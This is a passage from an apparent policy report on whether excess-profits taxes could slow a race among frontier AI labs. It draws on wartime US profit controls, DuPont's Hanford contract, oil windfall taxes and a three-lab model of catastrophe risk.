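The write-off rules would be a more promising model than the cap for this purpose. A government could require AI labs to deduct the cost of chips and data centers slowly, even if the equipment became obsolete within a few years. Like the contractor in the example, a lab would owe tax on money it had already spent. This would directly discourage new spending, whereas a cap with full deductions might leave the lab willing to build as much as before.

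But the contractors of 1940 were waiting for the government to offer better terms. AI labs sell to many customers, and limiting their profits from one would encourage them to serve the others. The Vinson-Trammell cap had this effect because it exempted foreign sales, making them more attractive than sales to the American military. A limit would also do little to slow AI if the government paid for data centers itself, as it did for most new arms plants.

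The delays ended partly because the government wanted the weapons. Congress lowered the cap to 8 percent on June 28, 1940, and suspended it on October 8. It had raised the armor price just as quickly in 1898 once a war began. A government that feared losing an AI race to another country would face similar pressure to relax its profit limits.

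## Profit controls in the Second World War, and DuPont's one-dollar fee

The law that suspended the profit cap on most warships in October 1940 also brought back the excess-profits tax. Within two years Congress raised the top rate from 50 to 90 percent and let the government reopen war contracts to reclaim profit. Officials put ceilings on most prices. Reformers had asked for much of this between the wars. Baruch and others had warned that industry would not take the risks of war production if the reward was too small.

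### Two ways to measure a normal return

President Roosevelt asked Congress for a steeply graduated tax on July 1, 1940. According to Tax Notes (2022), Congress responded with a complex bill that tried to meet his moral challenge and still appease business. Each corporation could exempt a normal return, defined as either 95 percent of its average profit from 1936 to 1939 or a percentage of its invested capital, and it chose whichever gave the smaller tax. The 1918 act, by contrast, had made companies pay the larger of two taxes.

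In the Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bill of 1940* (1940), the percentage was a flat 8. By 1943 it was 8 percent on the first $5 million of capital and fell in steps to 5 percent on capital above $200 million. Douglas complained that the steps penalized companies for being large.

The choice helped two kinds of company. One that had done well in the late 1930s could keep earning as much without paying the tax, while a railroad that had earned little on a lot of capital could increase its profits considerably before owing anything. Carl Shoup, a Columbia University economist, reports in *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42* that about 18,000 companies used each method for 1941. Those that used past earnings had about twice as much total income as the others.

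The fixed baseline years solved the problem that Nye and Lundeen had raised in 1937, since profits from foreign war orders in 1940 and 1941 did not raise the exemption. Congress also allowed for growth. A company that earned $2 million, $4 million, $6 million and $8 million in the four baseline years would have a simple average of $5 million. The growth formula instead took the average of the last two years, $7 million, and added half the difference between that and the $3 million average of the first two, for a total of $9 million. It capped the result at the best single year, so the company's normal profit was $8 million before the 5 percent reduction. More than half the companies that based their 1941 exemption on past earnings chose this formula.

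In 1942 Congress went further and let companies claim profits they might have earned if the baseline years had gone better. A flood, a price war, or a new distillery's lack of whisky old enough to sell could justify a claim. Shoup thought that a rate of 90 or 100 percent on such a complicated base would almost certainly ruin some companies unless they got special relief, but he worried that the law was becoming a collection of individual cases.

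Douglas also recalls that some early supporters in Congress still hoped the new tax would reduce pressure to join the war in Europe. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 brought the United States into the war before anyone could test that hope.

### What 90 percent left

The rates ran from 25 to 50 percent in 1940 and from 35 to 60 percent in 1941. For 1942 Congress set a single rate of 90 percent but promised to refund a tenth of the tax after the war, which made the net rate 81 percent. The National Association of Manufacturers had proposed a 90 percent rate early that year, before the Treasury did. The rate later rose to 95 percent, or 85.5 percent after the refund, according to the Tax Foundation.

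The example company from the First World War has $100 million of capital, averaged $8 million of profit before the war and now earns $40 million. Its capital would exempt only $6.15 million, so it uses its past earnings. Ignoring a small fixed exemption, its bill under the 1942 rules is:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exempt: 95 percent of $8 million | $7,600,000 |
| Excess profit | $32,400,000 |
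| Excess-profits tax at 90 percent | $29,160,000 |
| Ordinary tax of 40 percent on the exempt profit | $3,040,000 |
| Total tax | $32,200,000 |
| Refund after the war | $2,916,000 |
| **Profit left, including the refund** | **$10,716,000** |

A ceiling on total taxes would have lowered this bill a little. It limited a company's combined taxes, after the refund, to slightly more than 72 percent of its income, according to *Excess Profits Tax Act, 1950*, which describes the tax's Korean War successor. Even without the ceiling, the company would have kept about $4.2 million more than in 1939, when ordinary tax took about 19 percent of its $8 million. In 1918 it would have kept $14.1 million.

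The refund gave companies money for the return to peacetime production. The 1942 act also provided a generous loss offset, which let a company reclaim some of the tax it had paid on wartime profits if it lost money after the war or earned less than its exempt amount.

Congress had settled the 1940 dispute over write-offs by letting companies deduct the cost of approved war plants over five years, which saved them more as tax rates rose. Suppose a company that already owes the excess-profits tax builds a $10 million plant and expects to pay a net rate of 81 percent for four years and 40 percent afterwards. Deducting the cost over 20 years would save it $4.8 million in tax. Deducting it over five would save $7.3 million, so the owners would pay $2.7 million for a plant they may still be able to use after the war.

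### Reopening the contracts

In the spring of 1942 Congress considered limiting profit on all war contracts to 10 percent or less. Army and Navy buyers opposed a fixed limit almost as strongly as businessmen did, because they feared it would slow production, according to Time's *The Army & Navy Way*. Congress instead adopted renegotiation, in which government boards examined a contractor's earnings, decided how much was excessive, and either reclaimed that amount or lowered the prices of future deliveries.

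The first law did not define excessive profit. According to the Senate Finance Committee, a later bill required the boards to consider a contractor's efficiency, its success in cutting costs, its prewar earnings and how much of the capital was its own. These factors were meant to avoid a weakness of the Vinson-Trammell cap, under which a shipyard might gain nothing by cutting its costs. But contractors could not know in advance how generous a board would be. John T. Flynn, who had wanted to limit wartime profit to 3 percent when he advised the Nye Committee, attacked renegotiation in *Barron's* as a return to the cost-plus contracts of the First World War.

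*Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), a history of renegotiation, reports that renegotiation cut the affected contractors' average pre-tax profit from 18.5 percent of sales to 10.8 percent. After tax, their owners lost much less. James Lincoln, who owned a welding-equipment company in Cleveland, fought a demand for $3.25 million of its 1942 profit. The company lost only about $600,000 from the refund, because taxes would have taken the rest.

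The government's gain was smaller for the same reason. In the first 14 months the boards reclaimed $1.52 billion and obtained $2.03 billion in price cuts, according to Time's *Renegotiation Report*. The government would have collected almost 80 percent of that money in taxes anyway, so the net saving may have been little more than $700 million.

### Baruch's plan, a few years late

Baruch had wanted to freeze every price on the day war began. The government instead added controls one at a time, and the Office of Price Administration did not make March prices the ceiling for most goods until the spring of 1942. A presidential order later restricted wage increases. The result came close to Baruch's general freeze, with rationing and priorities alongside it. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, part of an official history of the war, credits Baruch's writings on the First World War with inspiring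 the best thinking about how to divide scarce resources.

The price controllers refused to let companies pass their profits taxes on to consumers. They also admitted to erring "in the direction of laxity" because the country needed more output. In *The Impact and Burden of Wartime Corporation Taxes*, written in 1943, the economists Keith and Brown of the Treasury's tax research division suggest that officials would have set tighter ceilings without the tax. They thought the tax made it easier to offer generous prices because the government would recover much of the extra profit.

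### Profits and production

The excess-profits tax raised $375 million for 1940, an estimated $3.4 billion for 1941 and $7.7 billion for 1942. By then it supplied two-thirds of all federal income and profits taxes on corporations. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Corporate Profits and Finance* gives the profits of all private corporations, in billions of dollars. The tax column includes state taxes and the ordinary federal tax:

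| Year | Top excess-profits rate | Profit before tax | All taxes on profit | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | None | 6.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 1940 | 50 percent | 9.3 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 1941 | 60 percent | 17.0 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 1942 | 90 percent | 20.9 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| 1943 | 90 percent | 24.6 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| 1944 | 95 percent | 23.3 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| 1945 | 95 percent | 19.0 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
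| 1946 | None | 22.6 | 9.1 | 13.4 |

Taxes took 70 percent of the increase in yearly profit between 1939 and 1943, the same share that Ballantine had estimated for the First World War. Profit after tax still doubled, though this overstates the gain because 1939 was a fairly poor year and prices had risen since. Taxes took a larger share after 1941. Between 1941 and 1943, profit before tax rose by $7.6 billion, but companies kept only $1.1 billion of the increase.

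*Time* reported that 150 manufacturers sold 26 percent more in early 1942 than a year earlier, but their profits after tax fell by 16 percent.

Production kept rising. Annual national output at current prices grew from $96 billion in 1939 to more than $197 billion in 1944, according to *Postlude to War*, another part of the official history. Some of this growth was inflation, but the number of people making aircraft, ships and ammunition also rose, from 0.7 million to a peak of 5.6 million. The United States built more than 300,000 aircraft during the war. Gropman finds in *Industrial Mobilization* that when American munitions output peaked, in late 1943 and early 1944, it almost equaled that of all the country's allies and enemies combined. The excess-profits tax rate was then 90 percent or higher.

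### Why companies kept producing

*Taxation of Corporations* (Crum, Fennelly and Seltzer, 1942) warned against taxing the last dollar of profit so heavily that companies lost their reason to produce as much as possible. Under the 1941 rates, a company in the top bracket paid 60 cents of an extra dollar in excess-profits tax and 12.4 cents in ordinary tax, and kept 27.6 cents. A year later it kept 19 cents, including a partial tax refund. Munitions output kept growing for at least another year.

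A small share of an enormous increase in sales can still attract a company, especially one that risks little of its own money. The government was now buying more than half of what the country produced, so contractors had little reason to worry about finding a buyer. It also built $16 billion of new plants itself, lent money to contractors, guaranteed bank loans and paid for some orders in advance. Baruch had argued in 1935 that investors would not risk their money in a war plant for a return of 3 percent, but in many cases the government made that risk unnecessary.

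The order of events supports this explanation. In 1940 contractors delayed new plants while they waited for Congress to remove the profit cap and improve the write-offs. Once the government had taken over much of the risk, raising the tax from 50 to 90 percent did not cause a similar standstill. As in the First World War, contractors seem to have cared more about who would bear the losses than about how much of the profit they would keep.

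Manufacturers also had fewer alternatives to war work. The War Production Board decided who got scarce materials and could forbid a factory to make inessential goods. A manufacturer that disliked its profit on airplane parts might be unable to return to making refrigerators because it could not get the steel.

The prospect of peacetime business probably helped too. Keith and Brown thought that most businessmen worried about their position after the war, and that a company that let waste spread through its plants would be less able to compete. They therefore expected even a temporary 100 percent tax to affect decisions less than people supposed. In 1946, the first year without the tax, corporations earned more after tax than in any year of the war.

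The effect of patriotism is harder to measure because it worked alongside the orders and the money. Northern Pump, a Minneapolis company, published a pamphlet calling renegotiation "Sabotage of Production," yet *Newsweek* said its head "Cusses Washington but Turns Out Stuff." Hensel and McClung, the Navy procurement lawyers, still considered profit the main incentive for fast, efficient production. The tax may even have helped output by making sacrifice seem fairer. Crum and colleagues thought that without it, workers would lose enthusiasm for the war effort and unions would have a stronger case for higher wages.

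The tax did hold back some production. A small, fast-growing company could exempt only a little more profit for each dollar its owners invested, and it often ran short of cash for wages and materials. Keith and Brown heard complaints that this was limiting war production despite the government loans. They also noted that mine owners could sometimes avoid the tax by leaving ore in the ground until peacetime. Congress gave mines special relief and fully exempted profits from twelve scarce minerals, which suggests lawmakers thought the tax could discourage production.

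The war therefore shows that output can grow very fast under a 90 percent tax when a government wants the output and pays for much of the expansion. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs that must raise their own money and find their own customers, because the same tax might slow them more.

### The plutonium works at Hanford

DuPont went further than any of these rules required. In December 1942 it agreed to design, build and run a huge plant for the atomic bomb project for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The plant, at Hanford, Washington, used nuclear reactors to turn uranium into plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. In the history of American war profits, this is the closest any company came to developing a dangerous new technology without profit.

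General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the project, wanted a company with enough experience to build a factory based on laboratory physics. DuPont hesitated. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves then appealed to the company's patriotism, saying that the bomb could affect the outcome of the war and that the President wanted the work to go ahead. Crawford Greenewalt, a chemist who became DuPont's technical manager for the project, later recalled that it "became a question of patriotic duty to do it, so we did."

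The company was also protecting its reputation. *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal*, a history of the reactors that made American bomb material, says that DuPont's officials hoped to avoid a repeat of the "merchants of death" criticism that followed the First World War and peaked in the Nye hearings. They kept careful records of how the company had entered the project step by step. When Groves prepared an official history, they sent him corrections and insisted that it say they had not joined for profit. These records are good evidence of how DuPont wanted people to see its decision, but a company so worried about its image had reason to emphasize duty.

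Turning down a fee also cost DuPont less than it would have in peacetime. If the company was already paying the excess-profits tax at 90 percent, it would have kept only $1.9 million of a $10 million fee, even after the refund.

### Protection without profit

DuPont gave up profit but insisted on protection against loss. The government agreed to pay all its costs, including a share of its general office expenses, and to cover any losses from the work. It also took ownership of everything the plant produced, which mattered because much of the waste would stay dangerously radioactive for a very long time. The company could leave nine months after the war ended. The contract committed it only to "attempt" to build and run the plant, according to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

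Greenewalt was equally careful about a smaller pilot plant in Tennessee. DuPont agreed to build it, but he wanted the University of Chicago to be responsible for running it. He wrote in his diary that this way "we get what we want and duck liability."

DuPont's employees kept their company salaries and benefits even though its shareholders gave up their profit. Engineers in industry then earned one and a half to two and a half times what the government or a university paid for similar work. *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal* concludes that DuPont could not have persuaded its best managers to volunteer without keeping them on company pay. A tax only on an AI lab's profit could likewise leave its researchers with large salaries and good reasons to continue their work.

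The work went extraordinarily fast:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2, 1942 | Physicists in Chicago achieve the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. |
| December 21, 1942 | DuPont and the Army complete a preliminary contract. |
| Early January 1943 | Two DuPont engineers recommend the Hanford site. |
| Mid-1943 | Construction begins. |
| September 1944 | The first full-scale reactor starts. |
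| February 1945 | All three wartime reactors are running. |
| July 16, 1945 | The first nuclear test uses plutonium from Hanford. |
| August 9, 1945 | A plutonium bomb destroys much of Nagasaki. |

The project's leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Wartime secrecy also prevented public argument over the site, because neither residents nor the state government knew what the land was for. *Supplying the Nuclear Arsenal* estimates that by the 1980s the same work would have taken at least ten years.

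### Why DuPont left, and why it came back

After the war DuPont handed Hanford over to General Electric, as its contract allowed. The best evidence of its reasons comes from 1950, when the government asked it to build a plant to make material for the hydrogen bomb. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont did not want to risk the "merchant of death" label again, which suggests that it had seen Hanford as a wartime duty rather than the start of a new business. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, said DuPont had not wanted the new job and had accepted only after the government assured it that the project was vital.

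DuPont again agreed to work for its costs and one dollar, and to give the government any patents from the project. Time reported that DuPont had only just received its dollar for Hanford, because the government had taken so long to close the contract.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. By 1955 the United States had added eight reactors to make bomb material, five of them at the new plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina. Its reactors eventually made enough plutonium for more than 20,000 weapons. Rivalry between the two governments drove this expansion, and DuPont's part in it did not depend on profit. If governments came to see advanced AI as a similar rivalry, they could pay labs to continue even after a tax had removed the commercial profit.

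DuPont was still an unusual contractor. Its other businesses supported it while it worked at Hanford for a one-dollar fee, whereas a lab that makes only AI models would have no other income. DuPont also wasn't racing another company to sell plutonium, since the government was the only customer and paid for every reactor. The case therefore cannot show how fast rival companies would develop a technology with their own investors' money if the winner could no longer expect a fortune.

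## What a tax on the winner does to a race

Gan's paper of November 2026 models three frontier labs that, unlike DuPont at Hanford, compete with one another. They share the danger of a catastrophe, and the prize tends to go to whoever arrives early. The paper does not include a tax, but its formulas let us work out what one would do.

### Three labs and a shared danger

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Labs that put 50 percent into capability research go from the first point to the second in 18 months. Cutting that share to 25 percent delays them by only about four months, because their computing power doubles every six months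 regardless.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would strike if none had happened yet, and adds it up over the whole period. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives roughly an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The baseline probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

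Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn how to control each new model before it arrives, but it also means the labs spend longer running models that are already dangerous. On Gan's baseline numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the risk.

The prize has the same proportions as in the example at the start of this report, where each surviving lab earns $10 whoever wins and the winner earns another $30. Arriving early improves a lab's chances but does not guarantee a win. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

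### What a month's delay must be worth

Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers speeding up by a month. Its chance of winning rises by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $0.50 when the prize is $30. On average the lab expects $20, its own $10 plus a one-third chance of the prize, so the head start adds 2.5 percent. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

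The lab weighs this against the extra danger. An additional 0.01 of cumulative hazard lowers its expected earnings by 1 percent, so it will accept up to 2.75 percent of extra hazard from its own speed. But each lab causes only a third of the industry's danger. A one-month slowdown by all three labs would therefore have to cut the total hazard by three times as much, 8.25 percent, before each lab found its own part worthwhile.

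Gan's general rule is that a lab accepts a month's delay only if the same delay at every lab would cut cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

- *N* is the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the value a lab loses by being paid a month later. It is 0.25 percent.
- *k* measures how strongly a head start affects the odds. It is 0.075, so each month ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08.
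- *p* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The prize is $30 and the three labs' own earnings are another $30, so *p* is 0.50.

The first term comes to 0.75 percent and the second to 7.5 percent, for a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. As labs slow down, each further month of delay removes less danger, and they stop slowing when the reduction falls below the hurdle. A lower hurdle therefore means a slower race. Under a common rule the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, because the labs would count all of the danger and none could gain on the others.

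Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from an example scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. He then chose *k* so that the model's labs race at that speed. This choice attributes to the prize whatever part of the assumed speed the model's other forces don't account for, so the model is not evidence that real labs race for money.

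### Taxing everything, or only the prize

The tax is this reference's own addition to the model. The simplest case is a flat tax on everything the labs earn. At a rate of two-thirds, each surviving lab keeps $3.33 and the prize shrinks to $10. A month's head start is now worth about $0.17, but the lab's expected earnings have fallen to $6.67, so the gain is still 2.5 percent. The prize's share of the stakes remains 0.50, and the labs race as before. This holds for any flat rate below 100 percent.

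Now suppose the same rate applies only to the prize. Each surviving lab keeps its full $10, and the winner gets another $10 instead of $30. The prize is then $10 out of a total of $40, so *p* falls to 0.25. For a tax at rate *t*, the formula is

*p* = (1 − *t*) / (2 − *t*)

The table uses Gan's results for *p* = 0.25 and for other experiments whose hurdles match those of taxes at about 60, 85 and 100 percent.

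| Tax on the prize | Prize's share, *p* | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Duration | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 60% | 0.29 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Two-thirds | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
| 85% | 0.13 | 2.7% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.1% | 37 to 55 months | 12% to 33% |
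| 100% | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no tax | 0.50 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The two-thirds tax cuts research by more than four-fifths but adds only 11 months to the race, because slower labs do their later work with much more computing power. Even a 100 percent tax does not match the common rule, because it removes the reward for winning but still leaves each lab ignoring two-thirds of the danger it creates.

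An actual excess-profits tax would fall between the flat tax and the prize tax, depending on how much profit it exempted. Suppose the rate is 80 percent, as in 1918, and the $10 and $40 are profits. If the exempt normal return is $10, only the winner pays, and the hurdle falls to about 3.3 percent. If it is $2, every lab pays. The losers keep $3.60, the winner keeps $9.60, and the hurdle is 6.1 percent. The tax with the smaller exemption raises more money but slows the labs less, because a lab that will keep little even if the industry survives has less to lose by taking risks.

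The tax's effect also depends on the starting value of *p*. The assumed racing speed determines only the product of *k* and *p*, so Gan had to choose a value for *p*. If the prize were 80 percent of what is at stake, and *k* were lower to keep the untaxed race the same, a two-thirds tax would reduce the hurdle only from 8.3 to 6.1 percent. If losers got nothing, as in the winner-take-all race that worries people most, *p* would be 1 and no tax below 100 percent would have any effect.

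An older model reaches a similar result in a different way. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a promise by AI companies to give away a large share of any enormous profit. In their model, companies can win by cutting back on safety. How far the leader cuts back depends on the size of its lead and on how much worse losing is than winning. Shrinking the winner's and losers' payoffs by the same factor leaves safety unchanged, as with the flat tax.

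The effect of a promise to donate profit depends on how much the companies value the donations. Suppose a company considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and the leader's lead is 0.1 on the model's scale. Without a promise, the leader chooses a level of safety that gives a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner must give away two-thirds of its profit and every company values the donations as highly as profit it keeps, the chance rises to 60 percent. If the companies consider the donations worthless, it stays at 20 percent.

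How the tax money is used matters much more in this model than in Gan's because the losers here have no separate business that escapes the tax. A government could strengthen the tax by spending the proceeds on something all the labs want. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often choose to join such a scheme, provided the promise took effect only once all of them had signed.

### When only one lab pays

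Gan also finds that if a single lab restrains itself, cutting research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three make the same cut.

A tax on only one lab would have the same weakness. By a rough calculation with Gan's formulas, a lab that alone owed a two-thirds tax on the prize would cut its research to about 3 percent, compared with 8.4 percent if all three labs were taxed. It would cut further because catching up by a month improves a lab's chances of winning less once it has fallen behind. Its rivals would still use more than 40 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 64 percent instead of 49. A national tax would have this problem if a leading lab operated outside its reach.

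Fewer labs would slow the race. With two labs instead of three, the hurdle is 5.0 percent, about the same as with a 60 percent tax on the prize. Carter Glass disliked the excess-profits tax for holding back newcomers, but someone who wanted to slow the AI race might welcome that effect.

### When the danger is smaller

The prize matters less if the assumed danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, again choosing *k* so that labs spend half their computing power on research. A month's delay removes less danger in this case, so a weaker incentive is enough to make the labs race at that speed. The hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, and the prize accounts for about 1.0 percentage point of it.

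A two-thirds tax on the prize would lower this hurdle to about 1.2 percent, a cut of a little over a quarter, compared with almost half in the baseline. Removing the prize entirely would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 25 to about 10 percent, while a common rule would reduce it to 4 percent.

If the probability that a full-speed race ends in disaster is below about 12 percent, the labs in Gan's model would spend at least half their computing power on research even without a prize. They would hurry because they want their earnings sooner and each bears only part of the danger. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those figures do not assume a full-speed race, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the case for taxing the prize is much stronger for someone who thinks a fast race would probably end in disaster than for someone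 who doubts it would.

A tax on the winner slows the labs only if they weigh the danger to themselves. A lab that thought its work was safe would have no reason to give up even a small prize. The tax also would not affect motives other than money.

The model also leaves out the cost of research. In the model, computing power grows at the same rate however little the labs expect to earn, so the calculation cannot show whether a tax would lead investors to fund fewer data centers.

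### Why a profits tax may not deter investors

In 1948 the American economist E. Cary Brown described a tax that would leave an investor's decision unchanged. The company deducts the whole cost of an investment at once, and the government refunds the tax value of any loss. At a rate of 80 percent, the government in effect pays $80 of a $100 investment and later takes 80 percent of the proceeds. The owners put in the other $20 and keep 20 percent, so their percentage return is the same as without the tax.

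Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave had made a related argument about risk in 1944. A tax with a full loss offset reduces an investor's possible losses as well as the possible gains. Consider a research project that costs $100 and has a 10 percent chance of returning $1,500:

| Tax | Result if it fails | Result if it succeeds | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$100 | +$1,400 | +$50 |
| 80 percent, full loss offset | −$20 | +$280 | +$10 |
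| 80 percent, no loss offset | −$100 | +$280 | −$62 |

With the full offset, the project is still worth doing. The investor could take on five such projects that succeed or fail together. After tax, the five would cost $100 and have a 10 percent chance of returning $1,500, the same as one project without the tax. Domar and Musgrave concluded that such a tax could lead investors to take more risk in total. But a lab may not have five equally good projects, or the cash to start them before the refund arrives.

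Without the offset, the same tax stops the project, because the investor would need a successful return of $4,600 to break even, compared with $1,000 without the tax. A high tax on success can strongly discourage risky research if the company bears its failures alone.

Most real taxes fall between these cases. Suppose a lab must carry its loss forward and can use the deduction only five years later. If it needs a 10 percent annual return, the $80 tax saving is worth about $50 today, and the project loses about $17 on average. The treatment of losses also favors large companies. A lab owned by a profitable company can deduct a failure from the parent's other profits immediately, while an independent lab may have to wait or go out of business first.

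Some governments have tried to remove this bias in the oil industry. Hebous and colleagues report that Norway refunds the tax value of losses during exploration, and that Australia increases unused losses each year by the long-term bond rate plus five percentage points. These rules encourage companies to keep exploring. A government that wanted less AI research would refuse both the refund and the interest.

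The deduction also matters when labs can spend more to improve their chance of winning. An extra $10 million of research might raise a lab's chance of a $300 million prize by 4 percentage points, a gain worth $12 million on average. An 80 percent tax reduces that gain to $2.4 million. The lab still goes ahead if it can deduct the research, which then costs only $2 million after tax, but not if it must bear the full $10 million.

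This is consistent with the result from Gan's model, in which hurrying lowers a lab's chance of surviving to earn anything. No tax law compensates a lab for that risk, so a tax on the prize could make a lab that fears catastrophe more cautious even if all its research were deductible. To have the same effect on a lab that considers only money, the tax would also have to restrict the deduction.

### When a tax speeds spending up

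Like the high rate of 1918, a temporary tax on AI profits could encourage deductible spending before it ends. Hebous and colleagues give the example of a company that already earns excess profits and could invest $100 for a return worth $90 in today's money. A 20 percent excess-profits tax applies this year and ends before the return arrives. Deducting the investment saves the company $20 in tax now, and the return escapes the tax, so the company gains $10 from a project that would otherwise lose $10.

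At an 80 percent rate, the company would break even on a $100 project that returned only $20. A company with no excess profits to deduct from gets no such benefit, so an established lab could afford more of this research than a new one.

A rising tax rate has the opposite effect. Suppose a lab spends $100 on research and deducts it at the ordinary American rate of 21 percent, so the research costs $79 after tax. If the lab expects to pay 80 percent on the proceeds, it would need $395 in proceeds to break even. But if the high rate starts on a fixed date, a lab that thinks it can finish and collect its profits before then has a new reason to hurry. A government could avoid giving labs a deadline by applying the rate to profits earned from the day it announced the tax.

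### The American oil tax of 1980

Oil offers some evidence of what companies do under a special tax, although the best-known American example was not a tax on profit. In 1980 Congress passed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax as the government was lifting price controls on domestic oil. Producers owed between 22.5 and 70 percent of the difference between each barrel's selling price and a base price set by law.

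Once controls had ended, a large company that sold a barrel from an old field for $32, against a 1980 base price of $12.81, would have owed about $13.40 in tax and kept about $18.60. The cost of pumping the oil did not affect the tax, except that the tax could not exceed 90 percent of the company's profit on the barrel.

A tax on the price of oil can make oil that is expensive to produce unprofitable, so it is likely to reduce output. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* estimated that the tax reduced domestic production by between 1.2 and 8.0 percent. The range is wide because the researchers assumed three different degrees of sensitivity to price and calculated the lost output for each, rather than measuring the actual response.

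Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, used monthly records from about 140,000 California wells to measure how a well's output changed when its after-tax price changed. The law taxed oil at different rates depending on its quality and on the age and output of the well, so wells that produced similar oil and faced the same world price could earn very different amounts after tax. Rao followed each well over time and used the other wells to allow for anything that affected them all in the same month.

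A 10 percent fall in the after-tax price reduced a well's output by about 3 to 4 percent. Producers mostly pumped more slowly, and few closed wells. For the $32 barrel, the tax cut what the producer kept by 42 percent, which would imply roughly 15 to 18 percent less oil from that well. The national effect was much smaller, because many producers paid lower rates and about a third of domestic oil was exempt by 1985.

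Rao considers these estimates an upper limit for a permanent tax. Congress had made the tax temporary, so a producer could leave oil in the ground and sell it after the tax expired. A frontier lab has less reason to wait, because a rival might win the prize in the meantime.

The result also depends on what the tax is compared with. *The crude oil windfall profit tax act of 1980* (1987) accounts for the price controls that the tax replaced. In 1979 those controls held the price of the oldest category of oil to about $5.90 a barrel. A producer who kept $18.60 a barrel after the tax was much better off than under the controls, although worse off than with neither. The tax may have reduced output compared with a free market even while the overall change in policy encouraged it.

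Evidence on new investment is thinner. The Department of Energy's *The Windfall Profit Tax* called the tax a deterrent to added investment and argued that repeal would slow the decline in production. But the department was part of the Reagan administration, which had long wanted to repeal the tax. Rao's method excludes exploration because it compares each well only with itself, and undrilled wells have no records. Exploration probably responds more strongly to the tax than pumping does, since a company that has not yet drilled can still avoid the whole cost.

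### The British levy of 2022

Britain's Energy Profits Levy, introduced in May 2022 after energy prices rose, is closer to an excess-profits tax because companies pay it on profit, but it does not exempt a normal return. The rate was initially 25 percent, on top of existing taxes on North Sea oil and gas, and a company could deduct £180 for every £100 it invested.

That deduction saved the company £45. If the investment later earned back exactly £100 while the levy was still in force, the company would pay £25 of levy on those earnings and come out £20 ahead. The levy took a share of existing profits while subsidizing new spending. A tax on AI labs with the same allowance would subsidize their spending on new data centers.

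The government later raised the rate and abolished the general investment allowance. The combined rate on North Sea profits is now 78 percent, according to an economist's overview republished by Georgia Tech (2026). The levy was due to end by December 2025, but the government has extended it until 2030.

Critics say that the levy in this form is driving investment away. OEUK's *Chancellor faces key decision on North Sea tax*, from the industry's trade body, forecasts that without reform production will fall by about 40 percent in the five years after 2025. The investment bank Stifel, in a forecast quoted by AGCC, a Scottish business lobby, expects that abolishing the levy would bring an extra £7 billion to £8 billion of investment between 2026 and 2030 and make production in 2030 40 to 45 percent higher than under current policy.

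These projections were made by or for people who want the levy abolished, and they differ widely. JPT's *UK Government Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax Until 2030* reports that OEUK has also put the lost investment at £50 billion, although that figure may cover a longer period. When a member of Parliament asked the Treasury for its own assessment, the minister replied that the government had considered the effect on investment and referred to the summaries it publishes with tax bills (Tomlinson, 2025, *Offshore Industry*).

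Comparing output before and after 2022 would not settle the dispute. By 2024 British production had fallen by about three-quarters from its peak, and most of that decline came before the levy. Prices also moved sharply. In *Oil and gas revenues*, the OBR, Britain's official forecaster, expected all taxes on British oil and gas production to raise only £2.7 billion in 2025–26. After war with Iran pushed up prices, the overview from Georgia Tech put the windfall tax's expected revenue for 2026 at £8 billion. A measurement like Rao's would need similar fields that paid different rates, but the levy applies the same rate across the North Sea.

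The price rise of 2026 gives some indirect evidence. The 49 largest oil and gas companies expected a windfall of about $272 billion, equal to 70 percent of their yearly investment budgets, yet their investment hardly changed. This suggests that taxing the windfall might not have reduced their investment much. But some companies may have been waiting to see how long the war would last or whether Congress would tax them. Also, unlike AI investors, few had spent money in the hope of winning this windfall.

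Selling access to a model a lab has already trained is the closest AI parallel to pumping an existing well. Training the next model is more like exploration. Rao's estimate, the most reliable of these, covers only pumping, but a tax meant to slow the race would have to change how much labs spend on training new models.

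## AI companies' accounts under the wartime formulas

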